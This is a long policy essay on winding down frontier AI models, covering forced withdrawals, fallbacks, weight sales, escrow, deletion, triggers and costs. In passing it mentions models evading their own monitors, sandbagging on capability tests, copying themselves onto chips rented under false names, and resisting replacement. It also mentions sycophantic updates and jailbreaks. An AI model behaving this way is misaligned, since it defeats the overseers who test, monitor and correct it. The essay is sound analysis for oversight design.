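| Anthropic's models at the Pentagon | The Trump administration | Up to six months, with exceptions | Rival models, after months of work | Contractors barred from using the models on Pentagon work |
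| Sora | OpenAI | About one month for the app, six for developers | Rivals' video generators | Loss of a creative tool |
| Ordinary retirement | The provider | Often 60 days or more | A newer model from the same provider | The cost of retesting |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | OpenAI | 76 days, as proposed | Other companies' models in Cursor | A narrower choice of models |

Everyone who gave long notice could do so because nobody thought the model too dangerous to run for another few months. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a risk but was willing to keep using its models while it looked for others. In a forced withdrawal, customers can't keep using the old model while they test a new one, so they have to do the 60 days of testing before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

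### A weekend and ninety minutes

Bank resolution depends on the weekend, when most customers don't expect service. If a bank closes at 5 p.m. on Friday and reopens at 9 a.m. on Monday, the authorities have 64 hours to work. The government's demand to Anthropic allowed 90 minutes, about a fortieth of that. A hospital also sends patients home on Saturdays, so its AI service has no quiet period in which engineers can change it unnoticed.

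Wexcombe's twenty engineers would need 14 hours to move its 140 critical uses onto their fallbacks, at two hours a move. In the time Anthropic had between the order and the cut-off, each engineer could finish two moves, so they would move only 40 of the 140 hospitals, banks and dispatch centres. In 90 minutes they would finish none. If the customers had already connected and tested their fallbacks, and an engineer needed only five minutes to redirect each customer's requests, the team could move all 140 in 35 minutes.

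Some dangers don't need a 90-minute deadline. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each technique by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures immediately for the worst cases and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

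A scale like this could also set the time allowed for moving customers. They might have a week if the technique works on one narrow task and only a few researchers know it, but only minutes if it works on everything and is already circulating online. The draft covers only people who misuse a model, though. A model that was evading its own monitors would need a separate rule, probably with no time allowed.

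### What has to be ready beforehand

Opus 4.8 was a convenient fallback because it was already running and many customers knew it. But the error message recommending it helped only people who could read and act on it. A hospital's automatic dictation system that wasn't programmed to handle the message would have stopped producing letters. The software needs to be set up to try the older model, which staff should already have tested.

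Automatic switching isn't right for every task. Gartner advises companies to choose the fallback for each task themselves, according to its risk, and to pause anything that can't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. A weaker model might be fine for summarising a consultation but not for listing doses, which would then go to the typists and a pharmacist. Greenberg Traurig adds that a regulated business may have to validate the substitute before using it. Wexcombe can help by keeping its previous model running at a low level, with enough spare machines for it to take over the critical uses.

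If a fault could affect several of a company's models, a backup from another company is safer than one from the same company, but Forrester warns against choosing a supplier merely because it is foreign. European and Chinese suppliers are also subject to export rules and to their own governments.

Anthropic's new classifier blocked one ability and left the rest of the model available, but the entire model was off during the 18 days of work and negotiation beforehand. A provider could build filters for the most likely dangers before launch and agree with the regulator on how to test them. On the Friday night, it could then tighten one filter and keep the rest of the service running.

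However, filters can also block legitimate requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions. A hospital should therefore test its discharge letters against the strictest filter setting, because a filter meant to stop someone from growing a dangerous virus might also block a letter about a patient infected with one.

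Anthropic also had no way to separate its customers by nationality. If it had, it could have kept Americans connected that evening. Forrester expects this to lead to bank-style identity checks, but a hospital would struggle to follow an order based on nationality. If 60 of its 300 doctors were foreign citizens, those 60 would have to dictate to a typist while their colleagues used the model, and the hospital would need everyone's citizenship on file.

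Customer tiers work better when they are based on what customers use the model for. At first, Wexcombe would keep access open only for the 15 uses that have no workable fallback. It would then restore access for the other 125 critical uses, and then for everyone else. The hospital's entry on the approved list should cover only its dictation system, so that its marketing office doesn't keep access.

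The government needs to agree to the list of approved users in advance, and even that may not be enough. Weeks before the shutdown, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. This damaged trust between Anthropic and the administration. The shutdown order contained no exemption for approved users, and it took 14 days to restore the model to a list of about the same length. A written rule about who may join the list, and a standing exemption that takes effect with any order, would have saved most of the 14 days.

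Running agents need the most careful preparation, because a sudden cut-off can leave the customer's records half changed, whereas Willison's script lost only a reply to a greeting. The benefits office can avoid claims that are approved but unpaid by making approval and payment a single step and saving a record after each step. Wexcombe's plan already lets agents finish their current step, but it also needs a time limit, such as five minutes, and a rule against starting new tasks. Anthropic's models kept answering for more than four and a half hours after the order, so a five-minute delay would matter little in most emergencies.

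If the agents themselves are the danger, Wexcombe should cut them off at once, without a warning or the five-minute delay. The benefits office would need software without AI to read the last saved record and give every unfinished claim to a member of staff.

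## Can a failed provider's model be handed over safely?

A model's weights remain on disk after the provider shuts down the last running copy, and if the provider is bankrupt, someone else has to take charge of them. A successor could use the weights to write the hospital group's letters on Monday, but a thief could use them to run a frontier model without oversight. Bank resolution gives little guidance on this risk, because nobody can copy what a bank hands over.

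### Money moves once

A deposit is a promise recorded in a bank's ledger. When First Citizens took over SVB's deposits, it became the only bank that owed customers that money. Similarly, a borrower owes each pound of a loan to one lender. An auditor can check a handover by comparing totals. If £80 billion of deposits leave one bank and £79 billion arrive at another, £1 billion is missing.

An auditor can't tell from an inventory whether a model's weights have been copied, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Suppose a departing engineer copies Wexcombe's main model, a 2-terabyte file, to a portable drive on the Friday night. The buyer still receives exactly what it paid for, and only a record of who opened the file would show that anything had happened.

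Choosing a trustworthy buyer lowers the risk of misuse, but it doesn't make the handover reversible. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on whether outsiders can recover personal data from trained models, classes sharing weights with one known partner as irreversible, just like publishing them to everyone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because thieves can copy weights without removing the originals, so a theft can go unnoticed. Bankruptcy probably raises the risk, since companies in distress have often cut security spending and staff, according to lawyers at Baker Donelson. Those cuts can also hurt creditors, because the law usually protects weights only as trade secrets, and a company that didn't take reasonable care to keep them secret may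 lose that protection.

### What has to come with the weights

| Option | Where the weights go | What else the option needs | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a rival | The buyer's machines | Safety filters, monitoring staff, serving software, customers' fine-tuned versions and data | That the buyer received the right file |
| Temporary public operator | They can stay where they are | Money for chips, and the provider's existing staff | Who has had access since the takeover |
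| Cloud partner keeps serving | They are often there already | Filters, customer accounts, people to watch for abuse | The cloud company's access records |
| Escrow | A custodian, before the failure | Serving software, filters, instructions, regular updates | That the deposited copy actually runs |
| Sealed storage | A guarded site with no outside connection | Keys held elsewhere, and money for guards | That the seals are intact and the file is the right one |
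| Deletion | Nowhere | A list of every copy | That the known copies are gone |

An inspector can easily check that two files match by computing a fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing the codes. There is no such test for whether a third copy exists elsewhere.

### Selling to a rival

A rival frontier company is in some ways the safest buyer, because it already has guarded data centres and people who know how to watch for abuse. But it may not want the model. Spencer Fane's lawyers rank a failed AI company's leases and contracts for servers and computing power as a close second in value to its data. A rival might therefore buy Wexcombe for its chips and engineers and move the customers to its own model. The hospital would need time to test the new model, so the sale terms should require the buyer to keep the old one running for, say,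 90 days.

The law can exclude or delay some buyers. American companies planning large purchases must notify the antitrust agencies and wait. Bankruptcy law cuts the usual 30-day wait to 15, but the agencies can extend it by asking for more information. A foreign buyer also faces the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens purchases that could affect national security. Its review can last 45 days and an investigation another 45, and the President then has 15 days to decide. Running Wexcombe's critical uses for those 105 days would cost $37.8 million, but its plan sets aside $32.4 million. A plan that relies on a foreign buyer therefore needs more money or a buyer the government has already examined.

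Export rules can further reduce the number of possible buyers. An order like the one on Fable 5, which covered every foreign national, would affect even an American buyer if some of its engineers were foreign citizens.

A domestic buyer with poor security may be harder to stop. Spencer Fane describes specialised funds that look for the data of failed AI companies, and such a fund could also bid for a model. No American law appears to bar a bidder simply because it can't protect a powerful model's weights, and a bankruptcy sale mainly aims to raise money for creditors.

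Creditors may also gain if a bankruptcy trustee sells copies of the weights to several buyers, which a bank can't do with a loan. If one bidder offers $350 million for sole ownership and five others offer $100 million each for a copy, the creditors get $150 million more by selling the five copies, but thieves then have five places to steal the weights from. Even a sole owner may not have the only lawful copy, because a sale generally can't remove a licensee's rights under section 365(n), according to Baker Donelson's lawyers.

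### The hospital's data

Wexcombe's assets also include the hospital's recordings and letters. The sale of 23andMe's genetic records gives some guidance on what a buyer may do with such data. According to Baker Donelson, the court looked at the formal privacy policy in force on the day the company filed for bankruptcy and ignored older statements on its website. It also held that state privacy laws still applied to the sale. The privacy ombudsman can advise the judge but can't veto the sale.

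A buyer that wants to train its own model on customer data faces more legal risk than one that only wants to keep the service running. Customers probably never agreed to that use, and Californian and European privacy laws restrict using personal data for new purposes. Spencer Fane warns that a buyer could face enforcement even after a court has approved the sale.

Companies also want to train AI models on failed firms' internal messages and support logs. These can contain confidential legal advice and other companies' trade secrets. An AI provider's archive may also contain notes on how testers got past the safety filters. Wexcombe should give those notes to whoever runs the model next and keep them out of any bulk sale of text.

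A fine-tuned version raises the same problem less visibly, because it may retain details from the patients' letters used to train it. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* points out that someone who holds the weights can query the model without limit and inspect its inner workings, while a service can restrict both. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's records can affect the result, gives a formal guarantee, but the provider has to use it during training and can't add it at bankruptcy. Removing one patient's influence exactly after training requires retraining at least part of the model. The simplest rule is to move a fine-tuned version only if the customer agrees and only to the company that will run the base model.

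### Leaving the weights where they are

Building a government data centre for a temporary public operator, the counterpart of a bridge bank, would be very slow. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what it would take to protect weights from the best-resourced state attackers. The buildings would need special shielding and controlled entrances, and no one could enter the most sensitive areas alone. The machines that hold the weights would run only approved software, and data could leave only at a physically limited rate. If the limit were 1 megabyte a second, Wexcombe's 2-terabyte file would take about 23 days to leak out. Larger authorised transfers would travel on encrypted drives.

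The standard is a first draft, and its drafters want laboratories to be able to reach this level within six months of deciding to. They warn that the slowest parts, such as buildings and specialised hardware, can't be added at short notice. A government that started on the Friday therefore could not be ready by Monday.

The authority could take control of the company and leave the model in place, much as the FDIC would take over a bank's parent and keep the subsidiaries open. The same staff would run the filters on the same machines, and nobody would need to make another copy of the model. The authority's first jobs would be to pay the engineers, cancel the access of people who have left, and save the access records before anyone can alter them.

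The authority might also find that two models need different treatment. The secure network in the draft standard has no outside connection and is meant for research and internal use, so a hospital couldn't send recordings to a model inside it. Wexcombe might have an unreleased model that belongs on such a network and an older one that writes discharge letters. The authority could isolate the first and keep selling access to the second. Creditors might object, because the unreleased model could be the company's most valuable asset.

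A cloud partner that already sells the model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft did with Fable 5, could do part of this job without a takeover. If the failed provider's contract lets the partner keep selling the model, a hospital that buys through the partner might notice little change. The partner would still need someone to update the filters and investigate abuse, which the provider's staff may have done.

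The cloud company may also be a large creditor and sell a competing model, so it shouldn't be free to read the weights. Hardware can help by keeping them encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank security work, and this method came fourth for importance. But Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of today's commercial AI chips don't claim their chips are protected against physical attack. The cloud company is best placed to carry out such an attack because it owns the building and the machines. Until the hardware improves, the cloud company's customers and the regulator have to rely partly on contracts and inspections.

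### Escrow and split keys

Companies already sell escrow for AI, mostly to protect the customer's side of the service. Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, a page advertising the company's own product, describes a vault that collects a supplier's prompts, agents, workflows and models every day. If the supplier becomes insolvent, its customers receive the contents and can run them on the same model or a different one. This would suit the small company that sells the hospital its dictation software, because the hospital could attach the software's instructions and connections to patient records to another model.

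Releasing a frontier model's weights to every customer in this way would be close to publishing them. Wexcombe's plan avoids this by releasing its copy to only one approved successor. The deposit needs more than the weights. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?*, a supplier's press release, lists technical documentation, instructions for setting up the system and running it in an emergency, and regular updates. A custodian should check that these are enough by having engineers from outside Wexcombe start the model from the deposit once a year.

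The release conditions also need care. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* describes a window in which the supplier can dispute a release, and a week-long window would be too long for the hospital. Insolvency is a standard trigger, but a bankrupt company's creditors might challenge a clause that takes effect because of the bankruptcy. A trigger such as "the service has been down for 24 hours" is probably legally safer and closer to what the hospital cares about.

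Wexcombe also has to decide who holds the key to the encrypted copy. If only the custodian has it, a bribe to one person could release the model. A standard method splits a key among several holders so that any two of them can rebuild it. Suppose the key is 7 and Wexcombe secretly picks a step of 3. The custodian gets 10, the regulator gets 13 and a court officer gets 16. The custodian and the regulator can together see that the numbers rise by 3 and subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. The custodian alone knows only the 10, so the key could be anything. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that reveals nothing about the key to a single holder. If the custodian goes bankrupt, the model stays recoverable because the other two holders can rebuild the key.

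### What providers have promised

Some retired models go into sealed storage. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on. It gave four reasons: some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular old models, researchers can still learn from them, and the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went further than anything he had seen from other laboratories.

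Anthropic's promise to keep the model files lasts for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It therefore helps in a forced withdrawal, when the company survives and might repair the model, but offers nothing definite in a bankruptcy. A wind-down plan would have to specify who keeps the files after the company is gone and how that is funded.

Storing a model's files costs little, but keeping the model available costs much more, and Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but left it available to paying users of its app and to developers who ask. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

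OpenAI's published retirement policy gives customers at least six months' notice before a generally available model is retired, unless safety or compliance requires the company to move faster, while a preview model may get only two weeks. A user on the company's forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asked it to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights, though one post is weak evidence that no such policy existed. OpenAI can bring back a model it still holds, as it did when it restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would retire the model there in February.

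*On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break its promise to preserve a model's weights if the model has highly dangerous abilities in biological weapons, hacking or improving itself, because someone might steal the stored weights or an AI system might copy them out. That seems right for the worst cases, but deletion destroys evidence that investigators may need, and the federal Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights after an emergency order. Splitting the key to the stored weights among several holders is a reasonable compromise while investigators work.

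### Proving that nothing is left

Deleting a dangerous model would be the obvious choice if anyone could prove that the deletion had worked. Suppose Wexcombe knows of 40 copies across two clouds, its test machines and its backups. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of surviving, because the deletion failed or someone had already copied the file, the chance that at least one survives is about 33 per cent.

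*MemTrust* (2026), which designs storage for AI systems' memories, calls physical deletion in a cloud "nearly impossible to verify". It proposes encrypting each item under its own key and destroying the key to delete the item. If model weights were encrypted this way, an inspector could watch one key being destroyed instead of searching 40 disks. But this works only if every copy was encrypted from the day training ended. The weights also have to be decrypted while the model runs, and someone could have copied them then.

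Mathematical proofs can help with the narrower question of which version of a model is in use. *ZK-APEX* (2025) presents a way for someone who has removed information from a model to prove it without revealing the weights. The proof can tie later answers to the altered version, but it can't show that the old version has been deleted. The paper says an archived copy may persist and that secure deletion often needs special hardware. A regulator could therefore verify which model is answering the hospital's requests, but would have to rely on Wexcombe's assurance that no other copy exists, backed by access records and penalties for lying.

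A US bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that isn't worth the cost of keeping. A three-year-old model might have no buyer but still be able to help with a cyberattack, and if the trustee abandons it, the only company left guarding it may be a cloud company that is owed money. Wexcombe's reserve should therefore pay for sealing or deleting the models it has retired as well as the ones it sells.

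### When the weights are already public

Nobody can wind down a model once its developer has published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes putting supervisors inside AI laboratories, but notes that once the weights are public, "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside".

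The bankruptcy of an open-weight model's publisher does much less harm to users. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) urges governments to adopt open-weight models partly because no supplier can withdraw them. If the hospital's model is public and the firm hosting it fails, another host can run the same file, so the hospital doesn't have to check its doctors' approved letters against a different model. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that a hospital running the model itself may have no supplier to compensate it for harmful or inaccurate outputs and must build its own safeguards.

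A failing provider could publish its model's weights so that customers could keep using the model. That would destroy most of the value its creditors hoped to recover by selling them, and anyone could switch off the separate filters that came with the model. No regulator could later reverse the release.

If a public model turns out to be dangerous, other companies have to take the remaining measures. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) looks to the sites that distribute models, the firms that host them and the businesses that build on them. Hugging Face could remove the download page, cloud companies could stop running the model for customers, and researchers could trace altered versions back to the original. But people who upload altered copies don't reliably keep the original's restrictions, and nobody can make users install a repaired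 version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restrictions without other safeguards push people to get the same models from less visible places.

Tse and colleagues put most of the safety work before a model's weights are published. Their framework, co-written with the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses the company's GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model, then gave more customers access through a service, and published the weights only after its safety checks. A regulator could ask for the wind-down plan during the service stage, because no one can carry it out once the weights are public.

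After the model is published, a filing rule could still cover large hosting firms, because they have customers to warn and machines to switch off. It couldn't cover a hospital that runs the model on its own computers. Someone there would have to hear about the danger, decide whether the letters can wait, and turn the model off.

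## Who would trigger a wind-down, and who would pay for it?

A wind-down plan works only if someone decides to start it and there is enough money to complete it. Banking law settles who makes that decision and who pays long before a bank gets into trouble, but for AI providers nearly all such rules are still proposals.

### What starts a bank resolution

Bank regulators step in when a bank has too little capital or runs out of cash, or when supervisors judge that either is about to happen. Under American law, if a bank's tangible equity (roughly, the owners' money in it) falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it or put someone else in charge. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of equity would reach that threshold after losing about $6.1 billion. Cash can run out much faster. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion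 on 9 March 2023, the day before it failed. British supervisors can act before a bank runs short of capital or cash, because their legal test is whether it is "failing or likely to fail".

A dangerous capability would not show up in the accounts. If Wexcombe's testers find that its main model can help design a virus, the finding does not immediately change the company's cash or debts. Its sales may even be rising, since the knowledge of biology that makes the model dangerous also makes it useful to drug companies. A supervisor's judgement could still work as a trigger, but the supervisor would need to understand biology and computer security as well as accounts.

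### Where the bank analogy breaks

Mehta, who proposed the AI counterpart to living wills, lists four places where his comparison with banks fails.

- **Nothing is conserved.** When a bank sells a loan, the loan leaves one balance sheet and appears on another, so an auditor can check it. A model can gain an ability because a user connects it to a better tool, and no ledger changes.
- **No market prices the risk.** Lenders charge a shaky bank more, and supervisors can watch the price. Nobody trades the risk that a model will help an attacker.
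- **The cycles are short.** Credit booms build up over years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or a few quarters, which leaves supervisors little time to think.
- **There is no lender of last resort.** A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but no loan can undo the spread of an AI system that is out of control.

These limits matter much less in a financial failure. An accountant can count Wexcombe's cash, its lenders price the risk that it won't repay them, and a government could lend it money. But Mehta borrows from banking for his plans to retire and shut down dangerous models, where the comparison is weakest.

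He anticipates the objection that regulators would end up with ratios and tiers that look rigorous but give false assurance. He replies that he copies the function of each bank rule without its form. He would have his risk scores tested in exercises, and corrected or dropped if they prove wrong.

That reply works better for some rules than for others. A capital ratio is useful because it forces action before managers admit there is trouble. An unproven risk score can't force action in the same way, since the company will dispute it and may be right. A living will is useful because it makes a firm find out who depends on what, and Wexcombe can do that without measuring danger. Until exercises show that a score predicts something, a bad score is a good reason to send in examiners but not to switch off a hospital's model.

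### Four possible triggers

A capability test can catch a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, but most of its alarms could be false. Suppose 2 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false. Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rates to confirm the first would cut the share of false alarms to about 13 per cent, but would raise the share of dangerous models missed from 10 to 19 per cent. It would be sensible to take steps that are easy to undo, such as tightening a filter, after the first alarm, and to withdraw the model only after the second, unless the possible harm is too great to wait.

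The misses could be worse than this, because some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, in which case both tests would give the wrong result. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, also notes that testers have no agreed method for measuring loss of control, or even how much a model helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A pass therefore means little unless the regulator knows how hard the testers looked. Mehta suggests weighting testers' hours by their level of access, with a full view of the model's workings counting as 1 and the ordinary customer interface as 0.2, so 1,000 hours through the customer interface would count as 200. He calls the weights placeholders.

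Companies may also choose tests they expect to pass, much as banks picked favourable assumptions for their own risk models. International rules now stop a bank's own risk figure from falling below 72.5 per cent of the figure a standard method gives. A regulator could similarly require some standard tests alongside the company's own.

**A serious incident** is harder to dispute, because something has already gone wrong, but people may blame AI too early. In November 2026, a run of outages and attacks hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the administration investigated and concluded that the incidents were not linked. A rule that withdrew a model on first suspicion might have stopped hospital letters because of a network fault at another organisation.

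An incident trigger also misses whatever its definition leaves out. The Kill Switch Act might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, for two reasons. The breach began in a test and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Definitions can also take years to settle. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

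Missing a real loss of control could do more harm than missing any other trigger, but the false alarms will mostly be ordinary mistakes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning from China's cyber emergency team that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important data. An agent that did this would have gone against its user's wishes, but the user could still switch it off.

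Monitoring can miss systems that hide what they are doing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud companies watch their machines for models copying themselves, but a copy that rents chips under a false company name might look like any other customer. Since a real case could get worse within hours, a provider should isolate a suspect agent first and investigate afterwards.

Low cash is the easiest trigger to measure, but it can mislead. A provider that spends $4 million a day, takes in $5 million and holds $400 million has enough cash to cover 100 days of costs. It would set off Wexcombe's 120-day trigger even though its cash was growing. This false alarm does little harm, because the first stage of the plan is a confidential talk with the regulator.

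The trigger can also go off too late. Suppose Wexcombe holds $600 million, spends $4 million a day and takes in $3 million. Its cash covers 150 days of costs, so it doesn't have to notify anyone. Then a lender demands early repayment of $360 million. The remaining cash covers only 60 days of costs, and Wexcombe has skipped the confidential stage. If half its income disappears as customers hear the news, the other half will make the cash last 96 days. The regulator should therefore ask for a list of loans that lenders can call in early, as well as the cash balance.

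### Who should decide

The company will usually know of a problem first, and it can act within minutes. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a problem with its output, as Zhang and colleagues note. That was a minor feature, and a company would find it much harder to withdraw a model it relies on for revenue. Promises are a weak safeguard, since eight of the twenty companies that pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so by the end of 2025.

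A specialist regulator could hold the wind-down plans and know which hospitals would lose their service. No US regulator does this today. Mehta proposes sending reports to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and having CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, assess them, but acknowledges that neither can demand reports. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the testers should have. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026, CAISI would test models before release but couldn't block them, and a company could release its model if the tests overran a deadline. Anthropic proposed a few days later that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks even OpenAI's version depends on CAISI having enough staff to keep up with every release.

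The Kill Switch Act gives its power to Homeland Security, presumably because a security department has secret intelligence and is used to acting quickly. But the department is less likely to know about everyday uses of AI, such as writing hospital discharge letters. Mehta also worries that officials could use safety powers to punish a company that has fallen out of political favour. He suggests a board with outside members, court review, and powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

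The best protection against that kind of abuse is to have a court decide at an attorney general's request, as Anthropic proposed in California, because both sides have to give evidence. Courts can also act quickly in an emergency, when American federal judges can issue a short temporary order before hearing the other side. But a judge ruling at short notice would depend on experts to explain the danger, and most of them would work for the government or the company.

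Deciding who should trigger a wind-down is easier when a provider fails financially. Bankruptcy courts already take charge of insolvent companies, so a regulator would need only the power to see the accounts, release the reserve and start moving critical users. For a dangerous model, it would probably be best to let an official act at once and have a court review the decision within days. Congress hasn't created either power. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January and wants his bill passed before then, but President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation.

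### The price of acting without published criteria

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that when an official can act quickly without written criteria for when he should, a company may not know what fix the government would accept. Lutnick's letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way round the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

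*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that two days later a senior official gave another reason, the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses, which had damaged trust. That criticism may have been fair, but other companies could not measure themselves against it. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon a few months earlier. That quarrel may have had nothing to do with the order, but without a published standard, outsiders could not rule out a connection.

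The company was open to government control in principle. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory outside testing of four kinds of risk, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Relying on export law is risky because a court could decide, during an emergency, that the law doesn't let the government stop the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the authority plausible and the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Export law covers the release of a technology to a foreigner, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that merely potential access to a technology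 doesn't count as a release. The rule Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence in a few countries, while his order covered foreigners everywhere.

Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, defended the order in Congress. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't voluntarily share their models before release (S&P Global). That threat may well improve cooperation, but it leaves a hospital choosing a supplier unable to tell which models the government might withdraw, or why.

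Officials can publish the level of harm that justifies an order and still keep the attackers' technique secret.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes a limited emergency power to order a model withdrawn. Congress would name the senior officials who can use it. Their order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force during a quick court review, up to a fixed limit. To get the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. Each developer would also have to state in its own safety framework when it would stop a model, so most withdrawals shouldn't need an order.

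Under those rules, the Commerce Department would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June to take its evidence on Fable 5 to a judge. It isn't clear who would have won, but the argument over whether the order was necessary would have begun within three days. The hospital from the earlier example would still have had 750 letters waiting by then. ARI's blueprint would let officials recall a model already in use, but it doesn't require anyone to arrange a fallback first.

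Zhang and colleagues would build the trigger into China's existing controls on new models, which require developers to register a public AI service and pass a security assessment before launch. They would add tests for catastrophic risk and a policy in which the developer states how it would respond to particular results. This fits China's emergency system, which covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In the response stage, a developer could suspend access to a model, including for its own staff, and cloud companies could cut off the hardware.

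The advantage is that a company knows the line before it launches. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on good tests and honest companies and may not work for dangers nobody has foreseen. It compares the proposal to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, and focuses less on fire escapes. A wind-down plan is like a fire escape, so China would still need to write one for its hospitals.

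### Users and data centres in other countries

A government that orders a company to stop a model can affect users anywhere. British and French customers lost Fable 5 in June without any decision by British or French officials. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, reported that the order had angered Europeans, some of whom saw it as a weapon aimed at them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a more likely explanation, that export control was the only legal tool available and happened to work through nationality. A law written for dangerous models could let officials stop the danger without treating users differently by nationality.

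The United States has much less power over a foreign company that runs a dangerous model on its own machines abroad. It can block access at home and put pressure on the company, but it can't send anyone to switch off the machines.

Bankruptcy has a similar problem. An American court's freeze on claims applies in theory to property anywhere. But suppose Wexcombe rents a third of its chips from a company in another country with no American business. That company might cancel the lease and wait for a local court to object. Many countries have adopted similar laws for recognising foreign bankruptcies, but somebody still has to apply for recognition, and the chips may be gone by then. The local government could also step in and keep the machines running for its own hospitals first, leaving less capacity for everyone else on the critical list.

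Governments are also tightening control over chips outside their borders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. A fallback in a third country can therefore depend on two or three governments.

Bank supervisors reduce these problems by agreeing on plans in advance, as the foreign regulators did for Credit Suisse. Mehta proposes the same approach, with common international standards that each country enforces itself and agreements to accept one another's decisions. The most useful agreement for Wexcombe would be a narrow one in which every country with critical users accepts the same list of those users and none seizes the machines while the reserve is paying the rent.

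### What six months would cost

Wexcombe's plan pays for 90 days. The Pentagon's six-month deadline for leaving Anthropic suggests that some organisations need longer, so the cost of 180 days is worth working out.

Computing for the 140 critical uses costs $240,000 a day and staff another $120,000, for a total of $64.8 million over 180 days. Computing for all 20,000 customers costs $4 million a day, or $720 million over the same period, about eleven times as much even without the extra staff. Customers would presumably keep paying, and the table's figures are based on the assumption that their payments still cover three-quarters of the ordinary computing cost.

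| What the plan keeps running for 180 days | Cost | Customers' payments | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical uses | $64.8 million | $32.4 million | $32.4 million |
| Critical uses, if their computing costs twice as much | $108 million | $32.4 million | $75.6 million |
| Everything, computing only | $720 million | $540 million | $180 million |
| Everything, after half the income has gone but the chip leases continue | $720 million | $270 million | $450 million |

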